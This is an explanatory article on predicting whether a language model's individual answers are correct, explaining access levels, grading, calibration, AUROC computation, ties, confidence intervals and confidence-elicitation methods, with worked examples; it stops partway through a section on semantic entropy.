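# Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct from its outputs, and what AUROC shows about such predictors

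## What is being predicted, and from what information

Correctness prediction means estimating the probability that a particular answer from a language model is right. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who asks whether two medications interact and gets a confident, incorrect reply with nothing in it to flag the error. Research on this problem goes by several names, including uncertainty estimation, confidence estimation and hallucination detection. Researchers usually judge methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as one half, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

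The *target model* is the model whose answers are in doubt. Given a question *x*, it returns an answer *a*. The label *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A *correctness predictor* is any procedure that computes a score *s(x, a)* meant to be higher when *y* = 1. The procedure might be a further question to the target model ("how sure are you?"), a count over repeated answers, or a second model trained for the job. Hayes and colleagues trained a model that takes the question, the answer and optionally the target model's name, and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. It is not given a reference answer, which would make checking easy but is not available to a deployed system.

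Some methods score the question rather than a particular answer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes confidence in one answer from uncertainty about the question, which measures how unstable the target model's responses to it are. Flipping the sign of an uncertainty gives a usable score for ranking, but turning it into a probability takes more work.

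### One answer or a whole task

Predicting whether a single answer is correct is a different problem from predicting average accuracy. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. That average does not help estimate the model's chance of solving a particular problem from the exam, even one that is plainly easy or plainly hard.

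A model's average performance on a dataset is useful to know, and some methods estimate it without labels. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026), for instance, aims to estimate an unseen model's overall performance on an unlabelled dataset. But even if such an estimate correctly showed that a fifth of the answers were wrong, a user would not know which ones.

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, studied predictors of success on whole tasks and on single rows, using 316 prediction tasks from 31 tables of survey, medical, financial and other data. A model's rating of its own skill at a task was a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance. On single rows, more extreme probabilities often went with more accurate predictions, but the AUROC for spotting the model's own errors ranged from about 0.4 on some tasks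 to nearly 0.9 on others. It tended to be high on tasks the model was good at, so scores for single answers seem to work best on the tasks where users need them least.

### Before the answer or after it

A score can come before the target model answers or after. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two quantities as different conditional probabilities:

$$P(y=1 \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(y=1 \mid x, z, a),$$

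where *z* is the reasoning that the model writes on its way to the answer. Suppose the target model, sampled ten times on one question, gets it right six times. The ideal score before answering is 0.6 for all ten attempts. The ideal score after answering is 1 for the six correct attempts and 0 for the other four. A question-only score therefore cannot separate a good answer from a bad answer to the same question. It can only separate questions that the model tends to get right from questions that it tends to get wrong.

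*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) includes a version in which the judging model is given only the question and predicts whether a named model will respond correctly, and another in which it is also given the response. In practice, the two setups can differ by as little as one field in the prompt.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured confidence before and after answering for the same models. Kale first told each model not to solve the problem, but to think briefly about its complexity and possible failure modes and then state a percentage. After the model had answered, Kale asked for the probability that the answer was correct. On mathematics, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence rose from 0.50, which is chance level, before answering to 0.79 after. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose only from 0.57 to 0.61 on factual questions and from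 0.72 to 0.75 on mathematics, and Sonnet fell from 0.77 to 0.70 on logic puzzles. The standard deviations across three random seeds were 0.05 or more, so only Sonnet's gain on mathematics is clearly more than noise. That gain is also expected, because working through a calculation exposes difficulties that the question alone does not.

Kale reports that a score produced after the model answers costs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as one produced before. The difference matters mainly when a low score would have led the user not to request the answer, because a user who wants the answer whatever the score would pay most of that cost anyway.

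### Three levels of access

The information available to a predictor depends on what the target model's provider returns. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities, and picks a token. Interfaces that expose some of these probabilities return them as logarithms, called *log-probabilities*.

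For example, a target model might be asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and wrongly answer "Sydney". The numbers below are invented, and each city's name is assumed to be one token.

| Access | What the predictor sees | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | "Sydney"; on request, "I am 90% sure"; on five repeats, Sydney three times and Canberra twice | black-box |
| Log-probability | All of that, plus the likeliest tokens where the city's name stands: Sydney 0.55, Canberra 0.41, Melbourne 0.02 | black-box, gray-box or white-box |
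| White-box | All of that, plus the logits of the whole vocabulary, the activations (internal numerical states) at every layer, and the weights | white-box |

With log-probability access, a single call shows which other tokens the model was close to producing, as well as their probabilities. If the runner-up to "Sydney" had been "The", as in "The capital is Sydney", a probability of 0.55 would be no cause for worry, since both openings give the same answer. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) describes a detector that uses the candidate tokens as well as their probabilities, whereas earlier detectors used only the probabilities.

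*Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) suggests sampling the model repeatedly when an interface returns no probabilities, and using the answer frequencies instead. Fifty random samples of the Australian answer would estimate Canberra's probability of 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.07. This takes fifty times as many calls, and it cannot recover the model's activations.

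The third column of the table is hard to compare across papers because they use "black-box" and "white-box" differently. Sam and colleagues call their method "completely black-box" although its main version reads next-token probabilities. Wang and Zhang use "black-box" only for methods that use no logits, and Hayes and colleagues likewise limit it to methods that read only text. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), puts interfaces that return signals beyond the text in a separate gray-box class. Another survey, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), counts token probabilities as white-box, as do Kale and the software package in *UQLM* (2025). The same method can therefore be labeled black-box in one paper and white-box in another, so it is safer to ignore the label and check what the method reads.

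The distinction matters more now because commercial providers increasingly withhold log-probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tabulates their availability for models released up to March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. Its o1 and GPT-5 return none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 20, but Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Anthropic's Claude models have never had it. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted the error message to expect from models in the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but reported getting some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1.

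Some interfaces still return log-probabilities, though. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, lists interfaces from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek whose documentation offers them for up to 20 tokens per position. This is consistent with Hsiao's table, because an interface can document an option that some of its models don't support. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent a test request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, mostly between 5 and 20 per position. A method that needs log-probabilities therefore works on a minority of available endpoints, and that minority excludes several of the best-known models.

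### How an answer comes to count as correct

Every test of a correctness predictor needs the labels *y*, which a person or program must assign. The simplest rule, exact match, counts an answer as correct if it equals the reference answer, usually after a program has standardized capitalization and punctuation. Sam and colleagues use this rule for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Many factual questions have answers that can be worded in more than one way, so some datasets list several valid answers, and a match with any of them counts. Kale grades trivia questions this way. For multiple choice, a program extracts the chosen option and compares it with the answer key.

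String matching can mark a correct free-form answer wrong. For example, "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" is correct but matches nothing on a short list of accepted answers. Researchers therefore often give another language model the question, the reference answer and the target model's answer, and ask it whether the target model's answer is correct. Wang and Zhang use GPT-5.1 as this judge for their open-ended questions, and Sam and colleagues use GPT-4o for mathematics and code. Hayes and colleagues use exact or approximate matching on 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and GPT-5-mini as judge on the five that need a marking scheme.

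"Correct" in this literature always means "graded correct", and the two can differ. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) started with 100 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and removed one, on the origin of French fries, because its answer was too disputed. It also corrected the labels of seven right answers that had been marked wrong, four by DeepSeek Flash and three by Claude Sonnet 5. Grading conventions also affect the labels. Hayes and colleagues label refusals and empty responses as incorrect, which is defensible, but a predictor can then score better by detecting refusals, which users can recognize without help.

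### Ranking and calibration

Scores can be judged separately on discrimination and calibration. AUROC measures *discrimination*, which is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. *Calibration* is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match how often the answers are correct. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct.

Weather forecasts show how a predictor can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose it rains on three days in ten. One forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every day. She is perfectly calibrated, but her AUROC is 0.5, and nobody could use her forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% before every rainy day and 80% before every dry one. His probabilities are badly calibrated, but his AUROC is 1, and anyone who notices the pattern can tell which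 days will be rainy.

Two formulas put numbers on the probabilities themselves. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the *n* scores into bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$, takes the gap between accuracy and mean score in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between score and label:

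$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. The first forecaster has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21. The second ranks perfectly but does worse on both measures, with an ECE of 0.59 and a Brier score of 0.45. Finlay and colleagues warn that a language model can likewise look well calibrated if it states its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even though that confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which differs between papers (Wang and Zhang use ten, Hayes and colleagues fifteen).

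### What the scores are for

Wang and Zhang name the main uses of these scores. When a score is low, a system can abstain from answering, check the answer against an outside source, pass the question to a stronger model, or refer the case to a human expert. Accepting only high-scoring answers is called *selective prediction*, and the share of answers accepted is the *coverage*.

These uses need different kinds of scores. Choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one works best with a score available before the answer, because the saving comes from not running the wrong model. This is the intended use of Zhou and colleagues' "assessors", which predict success from features of the question. Human review usually comes after the answer, and reviewers who have time for 50 cases out of 1,000 need only a ranking, so that they can take the 50 with the lowest scores. A company that wants its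 system to answer only when the chance of error is below 2% also needs to know how likely an answer with a given score, such as 0.98, is to be correct.

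## How AUROC is computed and read

A correctness predictor gives each answer a score, and anyone using the scores to accept or reject answers must choose a cutoff. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how the predictor performs at every possible cutoff, and AUROC is the area under that curve. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, trace the curve to radar signal detection, from which it soon spread to psychology and radiology. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area under the ROC Curve*, examined the area as a way to evaluate machine-learning algorithms.

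### From a sorted list to a curve

Suppose a target model answers seven questions, four of them correctly. A predictor gives the correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the incorrect ones 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. To draw the curve, we lower a cutoff from the highest score to the lowest, one value at a time, and accept every answer that scores at or above it. Each cutoff gives a *true positive rate*, the share of correct answers accepted, and a *false positive rate*, the share of incorrect answers accepted.

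| Cutoff | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate and joins the points with straight lines. Each correct answer moves the curve up, and each incorrect answer moves it to the right. Three answers share the score 0.8, so the curve moves up and right at once there, forming a sloped segment. The area under this segment is 1/6, because its average height is 0.5 and its width is 1/3. The rest of the curve runs along the top at height 1 and adds 2/3, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.833. A predictor whose scores were unrelated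 to correctness would accept correct and incorrect answers at about the same rate, so its curve would follow the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the area under it would be 0.5.

### Counting pairs

The same number comes from comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one. With $n_1$ correct answers, indexed by *i*, and $n_0$ incorrect ones, indexed by *j*,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_j\}\Bigr],$$

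where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The example has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The answer with 0.9 beats all three incorrect answers. Each answer with 0.8 beats two and ties with one, for 2.5 points, and the answer with 0.6 beats two. That makes 10 points out of 12, again 0.833.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, who until then had no intuitive way to interpret the area. They also pointed out that the pairwise count is the Wilcoxon statistic, long used to test whether one group's values tend to exceed another's. The equivalence holds however the scores are distributed, as they noted.

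An AUROC of 0.833 describes how well the predictor ranks a correct answer above a wrong one when given one of each. Users don't often have to choose between two answers when they know that exactly one is correct. The share of answers the predictor is right about and the share of errors it catches both depend on a cutoff, so an AUROC of 0.833 doesn't mean that either is 83%.

### What leaves AUROC unchanged

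Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Squaring the seven scores, for example, turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.8 into 0.64 but keeps the answers in the same order, with the same ties. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this property among the reasons for the measure's popularity. It lets researchers compare scores on unrelated scales, such as a stated percentage and a count of agreeing answers, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as its reason for using AUROC. It also means that AUROC ignores calibration, as the example of the second weather forecaster showed. The function must be *strictly* increasing because otherwise it can create new ties. Replacing each of the seven scores with 1 if it is at least 0.5 and 0 if it is lower does this, and AUROC falls to 8 out of 12, or 0.667.

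The proportion of correct answers doesn't affect AUROC either, provided that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. If the example had ten copies of each incorrect answer, the predictor would get 100 points from 120 pairs instead of 10 from 12, leaving AUROC unchanged. With new answers instead of copies, AUROC would vary by chance but be the same on average. This makes it convenient for comparing conditions with very different class proportions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses AUROC partly because its models declined to answer between 6% and 83% of the time. By contrast, the share of accepted answers that are correct depends on the overall proportion of correct answers.

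This condition often fails in practice. A harder test set has different errors as well as more of them. AUROC rises if the target model's outputs show uncertainty on the hard questions, because the added errors then get low scores. It falls if the outputs express confidence in wrong answers to those questions.

AUROC is the same whether the task is to detect correct answers or to detect errors, as long as the score is reversed too. If a correct answer has a score of 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.5, their error scores are 0.1 and 0.5, so the incorrect answer now ranks higher, as it should. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) counts errors as the positive class, while *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) counts correct answers, but this difference alone does not make their AUROCs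 incomparable. Reversing only the score, or only the labels, turns an AUROC of *A* into 1 − *A*, so the example's 0.833 would become 0.167.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) lacks this symmetry, so its value depends on which class is treated as positive. *LoRU* (2026) treats incorrect answers as positive for AUROC but correct ones as positive for AUPRC.

### Ties

Text-only methods produce many ties because their scores take few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B how confident it was when classifying the sentiment of film reviews. It gave only eight different values over the whole dataset, and more than half of its scores were 95%. If half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones get 95%, a quarter of all pairs of one correct and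 one incorrect answer tie at that value alone.

Repeated sampling has the same limitation. A score that counts how many of five further answers agree with the first can take six values, from zero to five. The entropy of five answers can take seven values, one for each possible combination of group sizes when matching answers are grouped together.

Half credit for a tie is the average result of breaking it with a coin toss. Two of the example's 12 pairs tie, so AUROC would be 9/12, or 0.75, with no credit for ties and 11/12, or 0.917, with full credit. On the graph, giving no credit replaces the slope with a step that goes right and then up, while giving full credit replaces it with a step that goes up and then right.

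Papers don't always state how they count ties. *ChainUQ* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that the correct response gets the higher score, with no term for ties. Taken literally, that definition would give an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5 to a predictor that gives every response the same score. The paper's reported figures probably follow the usual convention anyway, because software that joins the points of the ROC curve with straight lines, as Robin and colleagues' package does, automatically gives ties half credit. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2019) argues that AUROC alone can mislead when a predictor has only a few values, and recommends that authors state how they treat ties.

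Joining a curve's points with steps instead of straight lines can change how methods rank on measures related to AUROC. Merdjanovska and colleagues also computed the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods, at 0.808, when they used straight lines, but last, at 0.683, when they used steps.

Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026), in *B-CARE*, measured how much ties can lower AUROC under the usual convention. Their predictor is designed to detect errors by models that classify whether a text favors or opposes something. A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, rates the evidence for each possible label from 0 to 3 and is not given the target model's choice. The risk score is the highest rating among the other labels minus the rating of the chosen one, so it has only seven possible values, from −3 to 3. Sabbaghan and Caragea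 compared this score with the probability that the same Llama model assigns to the chosen label.

On 800 texts about COVID-19, this probability took about 790 different values. Its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.83, depending on the target model, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for the seven-value score. Between 21% and 24% of the pairs tied on the seven-value score, and these ties accounted for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the gap. When Sabbaghan and Caragea used the probability only to break ties, the seven-value score's AUROC rose to between 0.77 and 0.79. Giving ties no credit would have lowered its original AUROC by about 0.11.

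A coarse score can do as well as a finer one. On the other three datasets, the seven-value score's AUROC was 0.005 to 0.052 higher than the probability's, and the two averages over all 12 combinations of dataset and target model were practically equal (0.760 and 0.761). Breaking ties raises AUROC only if the finer score adds information about correctness. Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted the digits of the stated confidence by their token probabilities, which increased the number of distinct values on the film reviews from eight to 630, but average AUROC over four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

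Hanley and McNeil thought that ties make the AUROC too low. In their example, a radiologist rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale. The AUROC was 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. The higher figure makes sense for a radiologist, whose impression of a scan is finer than five categories. But if a language model states 95% confidence for half of its answers, a user who relies on that statement has no finer score, so the lower figure seems right for this purpose.

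### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample of answers from the same target model would give a somewhat different AUROC. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}},$$

where *A* is the AUROC. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random correct answers both outscore one random incorrect answer, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random correct answer outscores two random incorrect ones. Both can be estimated from the data. For planning, Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations

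$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

The formula includes $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ because the pairs share answers. Ten correct and 190 incorrect answers make 1,900 pairs, but each correct answer is in 190 of them, and one that happens to get a low score can score below the incorrect answer in most of those.

At an AUROC of 0.8, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. With 10 correct and 190 incorrect answers, the standard error is 0.085, and a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 0.63 to 0.97. With 500 of each, the standard error is 0.014 and the interval runs from 0.77 to 0.83. The smaller class limits precision. With 10 correct answers and unlimited incorrect ones, the standard error would still be 0.084.

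These approximations are rough when the classes are very unequal. They assume a particular asymmetric shape for the score distributions, so counting errors as the positive class gives 0.055 instead of 0.085 for the same 200 answers. This problem disappears when the classes are equal. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.851 on a balanced sample of 200 cases, with an interval of 0.80 to 0.90 from resampling, and the formula gives the same interval.

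*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026), an audit of models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, shows what happens when correct answers are scarce. Mittal and Mittal asked each of two 3-billion-parameter models, compressed to 4-bit precision, 200 trivia questions. Llama-3.2-3B answered 12 correctly and Qwen2.5-3B answered 5. They then tested four detectors. Token margin is computed from the model's token probabilities. The other three compare the answer with five further samples. Lexical overlap measures shared wording, semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning, and SelfCheckGPT checks for contradictions.

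| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B, 12 correct | Qwen2.5-3B, 5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573 to 0.838) | 0.887 (0.815 to 0.946) |
| Lexical overlap | 0.836 (0.746 to 0.908) | 0.873 (0.767 to 0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859) | 0.892 (0.798 to 0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543 to 0.883) | 0.856 (0.720 to 0.960) |

The 95% intervals, in parentheses, are between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. Mittal and Mittal emphasize that the order of the detectors "actively inverts" from one model to the other, with a rank correlation of −0.80. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated orderings of four detectors would disagree at least this much one time in six, and the best and worst detectors on Qwen differ by only 0.036. The finding that lexical overlap, which takes little compute, is statistically indistinguishable from the more elaborate methods is also weak evidence,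 because with intervals this wide even a difference of 0.1 could easily go unnoticed. They acknowledge that the small number of correct answers should temper claims about the ranking on either model.

### Bootstrap intervals

Most recent papers get their intervals from the *bootstrap*, which uses the test set as a stand-in for the population of answers. A program draws answers from the test set at random, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size. Some answers appear more than once and others not at all. The program computes AUROC on this new set, repeats the procedure a thousand times or more, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

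By default, Robin and colleagues' package draws correct and incorrect answers separately, so each new set has as many of each as the original. This is called a *stratified* bootstrap, and Mittal and Mittal use it too. Without stratification, about 6 in every 1,000 new sets drawn from Qwen's answers would contain none of its five correct answers, and AUROC would be undefined for those sets. Even with stratification, every new set draws its correct answers from the same five, so if those five happen to be unusually easy to recognize, the interval will be too high and probably too narrow.

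If a test set has several answers to each question, resampling the answers individually also makes the interval too narrow, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The usual remedy is to resample whole questions, as *LoRU* does.

A bootstrap interval covers only the variation that the resampling reproduces. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, reports intervals for the AUROC of Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence of 0.72 to 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.51 to 0.67 on TruthfulQA, where the sample was smaller. Its procedure doesn't regenerate or regrade the answers or refit the detectors, so the intervals leave out any variation from those steps.

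AUROC can also depend on how researchers combine results from different parts of a test set. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) divides its data into five parts, or folds, and tests detectors on one fold at a time. On a dataset of 30 long-text questions, the Gated Hybrid detector came first when the AUROCs of the five folds were averaged, at 0.731. When all predictions were pooled before computing AUROC, it fell to 0.688 and another detector led with 0.728. With so few questions, neither lead is strong evidence that one detector is better. The two methods can
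 give different results because averaging compares answers only within a fold of about six questions, while pooling also compares answers from different folds, whose scores may not be on the same scale.

### Comparing two predictors on the same answers

Hanley and McNeil also calculated how many answers are needed to detect a difference between two predictors' AUROCs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, each predictor needs 463 correct and 463 incorrect answers. This assumes that each predictor is tested on a separate set of answers. Testing both on the same set usually takes far fewer answers, and their follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), covers that case.

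The saving comes from correlation. If a test set happens to contain many fluent, confident errors, both predictors will probably do badly on it, and the difference between them will change less than either AUROC. In symbols,

$$\text{Var}(A_1 - A_2) = \text{Var}(A_1) + \text{Var}(A_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A_1, A_2).$$

Suppose the AUROCs of two predictors differ by 0.04 and each has a standard error of 0.03. If the predictors were tested on separate test sets, the difference has a standard error of 0.042 and could easily be due to chance. If they were tested on the same set and their AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.019, and the difference is just over two standard errors. So when two predictors are tested on the same answers, overlapping confidence intervals don't show that they are equally good.

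*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) showed how to estimate these variances and the covariance without assuming any distribution for the scores. For each correct answer, the method takes the share of incorrect answers that it outscores, counting ties as one half. In the seven-answer example, these shares are 1, 0.833, 0.833 and 0.667. For each incorrect answer, it takes the share of correct answers that outscore it, which gives 0.5, 1 and 1. Both lists average 0.833, the AUROC. To estimate the variance of the AUROC, the method divides the variance of each list by the list's length and adds the two results. The square root of that sum is the standard error, 0.18 in this example. With two predictors, the method makes both lists for each predictor and estimates the covariance from how the corresponding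 lists vary together. DeLong's test divides the difference in AUROC by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

The bootstrap can also compare two predictors' AUROCs if both are scored on identical resamples, as Agnimo and colleagues do. *Pinocchio* reports results from both approaches on 1,953 held-out answers. Its trained predictor had an AUROC interval of 0.847 to 0.879. The best baseline tested on all of those answers reached 0.649, and DeLong's test gave *p* < 0.001 against each such baseline. These tests exclude two other baselines, which cover only 1,376 of the answers. The choice of test hardly matters for a gap of more than 0.2, but it does for the differences of a few hundredths that separate many published methods.

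*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that DeLong's test assumes both predictors are fixed and the test data are independent of the training data, and that it accounts only for the choice of test sample. Retraining a predictor on different examples might change its AUROC by more than the test allows for.

When many comparisons are tested, some are likely to look significant by chance. Sabbaghan and Caragea made 156 paired bootstrap comparisons between their predictor and 13 others, without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Their predictor was significantly better in 122 and significantly worse in 11. If there were no real differences, about eight significant results would be expected by chance, so the overall advantage is clearly real, but any single narrow win might not be. Against the simplest baseline, the target model's own probability for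 its chosen label, their predictor was significantly better in four comparisons, significantly worse in four, and not significantly different in four.

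## Asking for confidence and comparing repeated answers

The simplest correctness predictors need no labelled data. A user can ask the target model how confident it is, or ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, and some methods do both.

### Stated confidence

*Verbalized confidence* is a probability or degree of certainty that a model writes in its output. How useful it is depends on the request, and Wang and Zhang compare four kinds of request.

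The simplest method is to ask the model to reason step by step, answer, and then rate its confidence in the answer, usually from 0 to 100. Working through the problem first may reveal difficulties that lower the rating. But the model rates only the answer it has just argued for, and the prompt doesn't require it to consider alternatives.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues proposed the *TopK* prompt, in which the user asks a model for several candidate answers and a probability for each. If asked for two candidates for the capital of Australia, a model might write "Sydney 0.6, Canberra 0.5". The probabilities don't have to add up to one.

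The probabilities in a *verbalized probability distribution* (VPD) must add up to one, and for open-ended questions the options include "none of the above". Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write "Sydney 0.5, Canberra 0.35, none of the above 0.15". The extra option lets the model assign some probability to all of its candidates being wrong.

The fourth approach converts hedging phrases in the answer to scores instead of asking the model for a number. For example, "I am not very sure" might become 0.3. The scores can be based on people's ratings of the phrases or on a small labelled set, or a second language model can score each phrase in context.

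An older method gets a finer score from a yes-or-no question. Kadavath and colleagues introduced *P(True)* in 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. It shows the model an answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the affirmative token. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, compute it as

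$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.08, P(True) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. This method needs access to log-probabilities, but the name is now also used for scores obtained without them. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports a P(True) for Claude Sonnet 5. That figure presumably comes from the model's text, since Anthropic's interface has not offered log-probabilities.

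On the 99 TriviaQA questions, the confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Sonnet. P(True) had AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.959, so each method did better on one model. DeepSeek answered only nine questions wrong, too few to show which method is better for it. Agreement among repeated samples had much lower AUROCs, 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet.

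Small models do much worse, because they tend to state the same confidence for everything. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683 when models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave numeric ratings. Only 3% to 13% of the responses fell below the top of the scale, and all of the ranking information came from those few. A score with just two values shows why this limits AUROC. If *b* is the share of incorrect answers that get the lower value and *a* is the share of correct answers that do,

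$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b-a}{2}.$$

A model that reports less than full confidence on 20% of its errors and 4% of its correct answers has an AUROC of 0.58. No cutoff can separate the other 80% of its errors from the 96% of correct answers that also get full confidence.

The small models' stated confidence did contain some information about difficulty, however. The instruction-tuned models' average confidence on each question had a correlation of 0.50 with the question's difficulty, but a single model's rating was too coarse to show much of this information.

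### Comparing repeated answers

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Repeating a question can therefore produce different answers. *Self-consistency* is the share of *K* answers that match the most common one, $\hat a$:

$$\text{SC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{a_i = \hat a\}.$$

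This works well for numbers and multiple-choice options. Free text is harder, because the same answer can come in many wordings. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. A version that needs only text has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Suppose someone asks a model five times which river flows through Vienna, and it answers "The Danube", "Danube", "It's the Danube", "The river is the Danube" and "The Rhine".
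2. Compare every pair with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model trained to judge whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. Here the groups have four answers and one.
3. Compute the entropy of the group shares $p_k$, which is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$.

If five answers fall into groups of four and one, the entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. Five matching answers would give 0, and five different ones would give ln 5, or 1.61.

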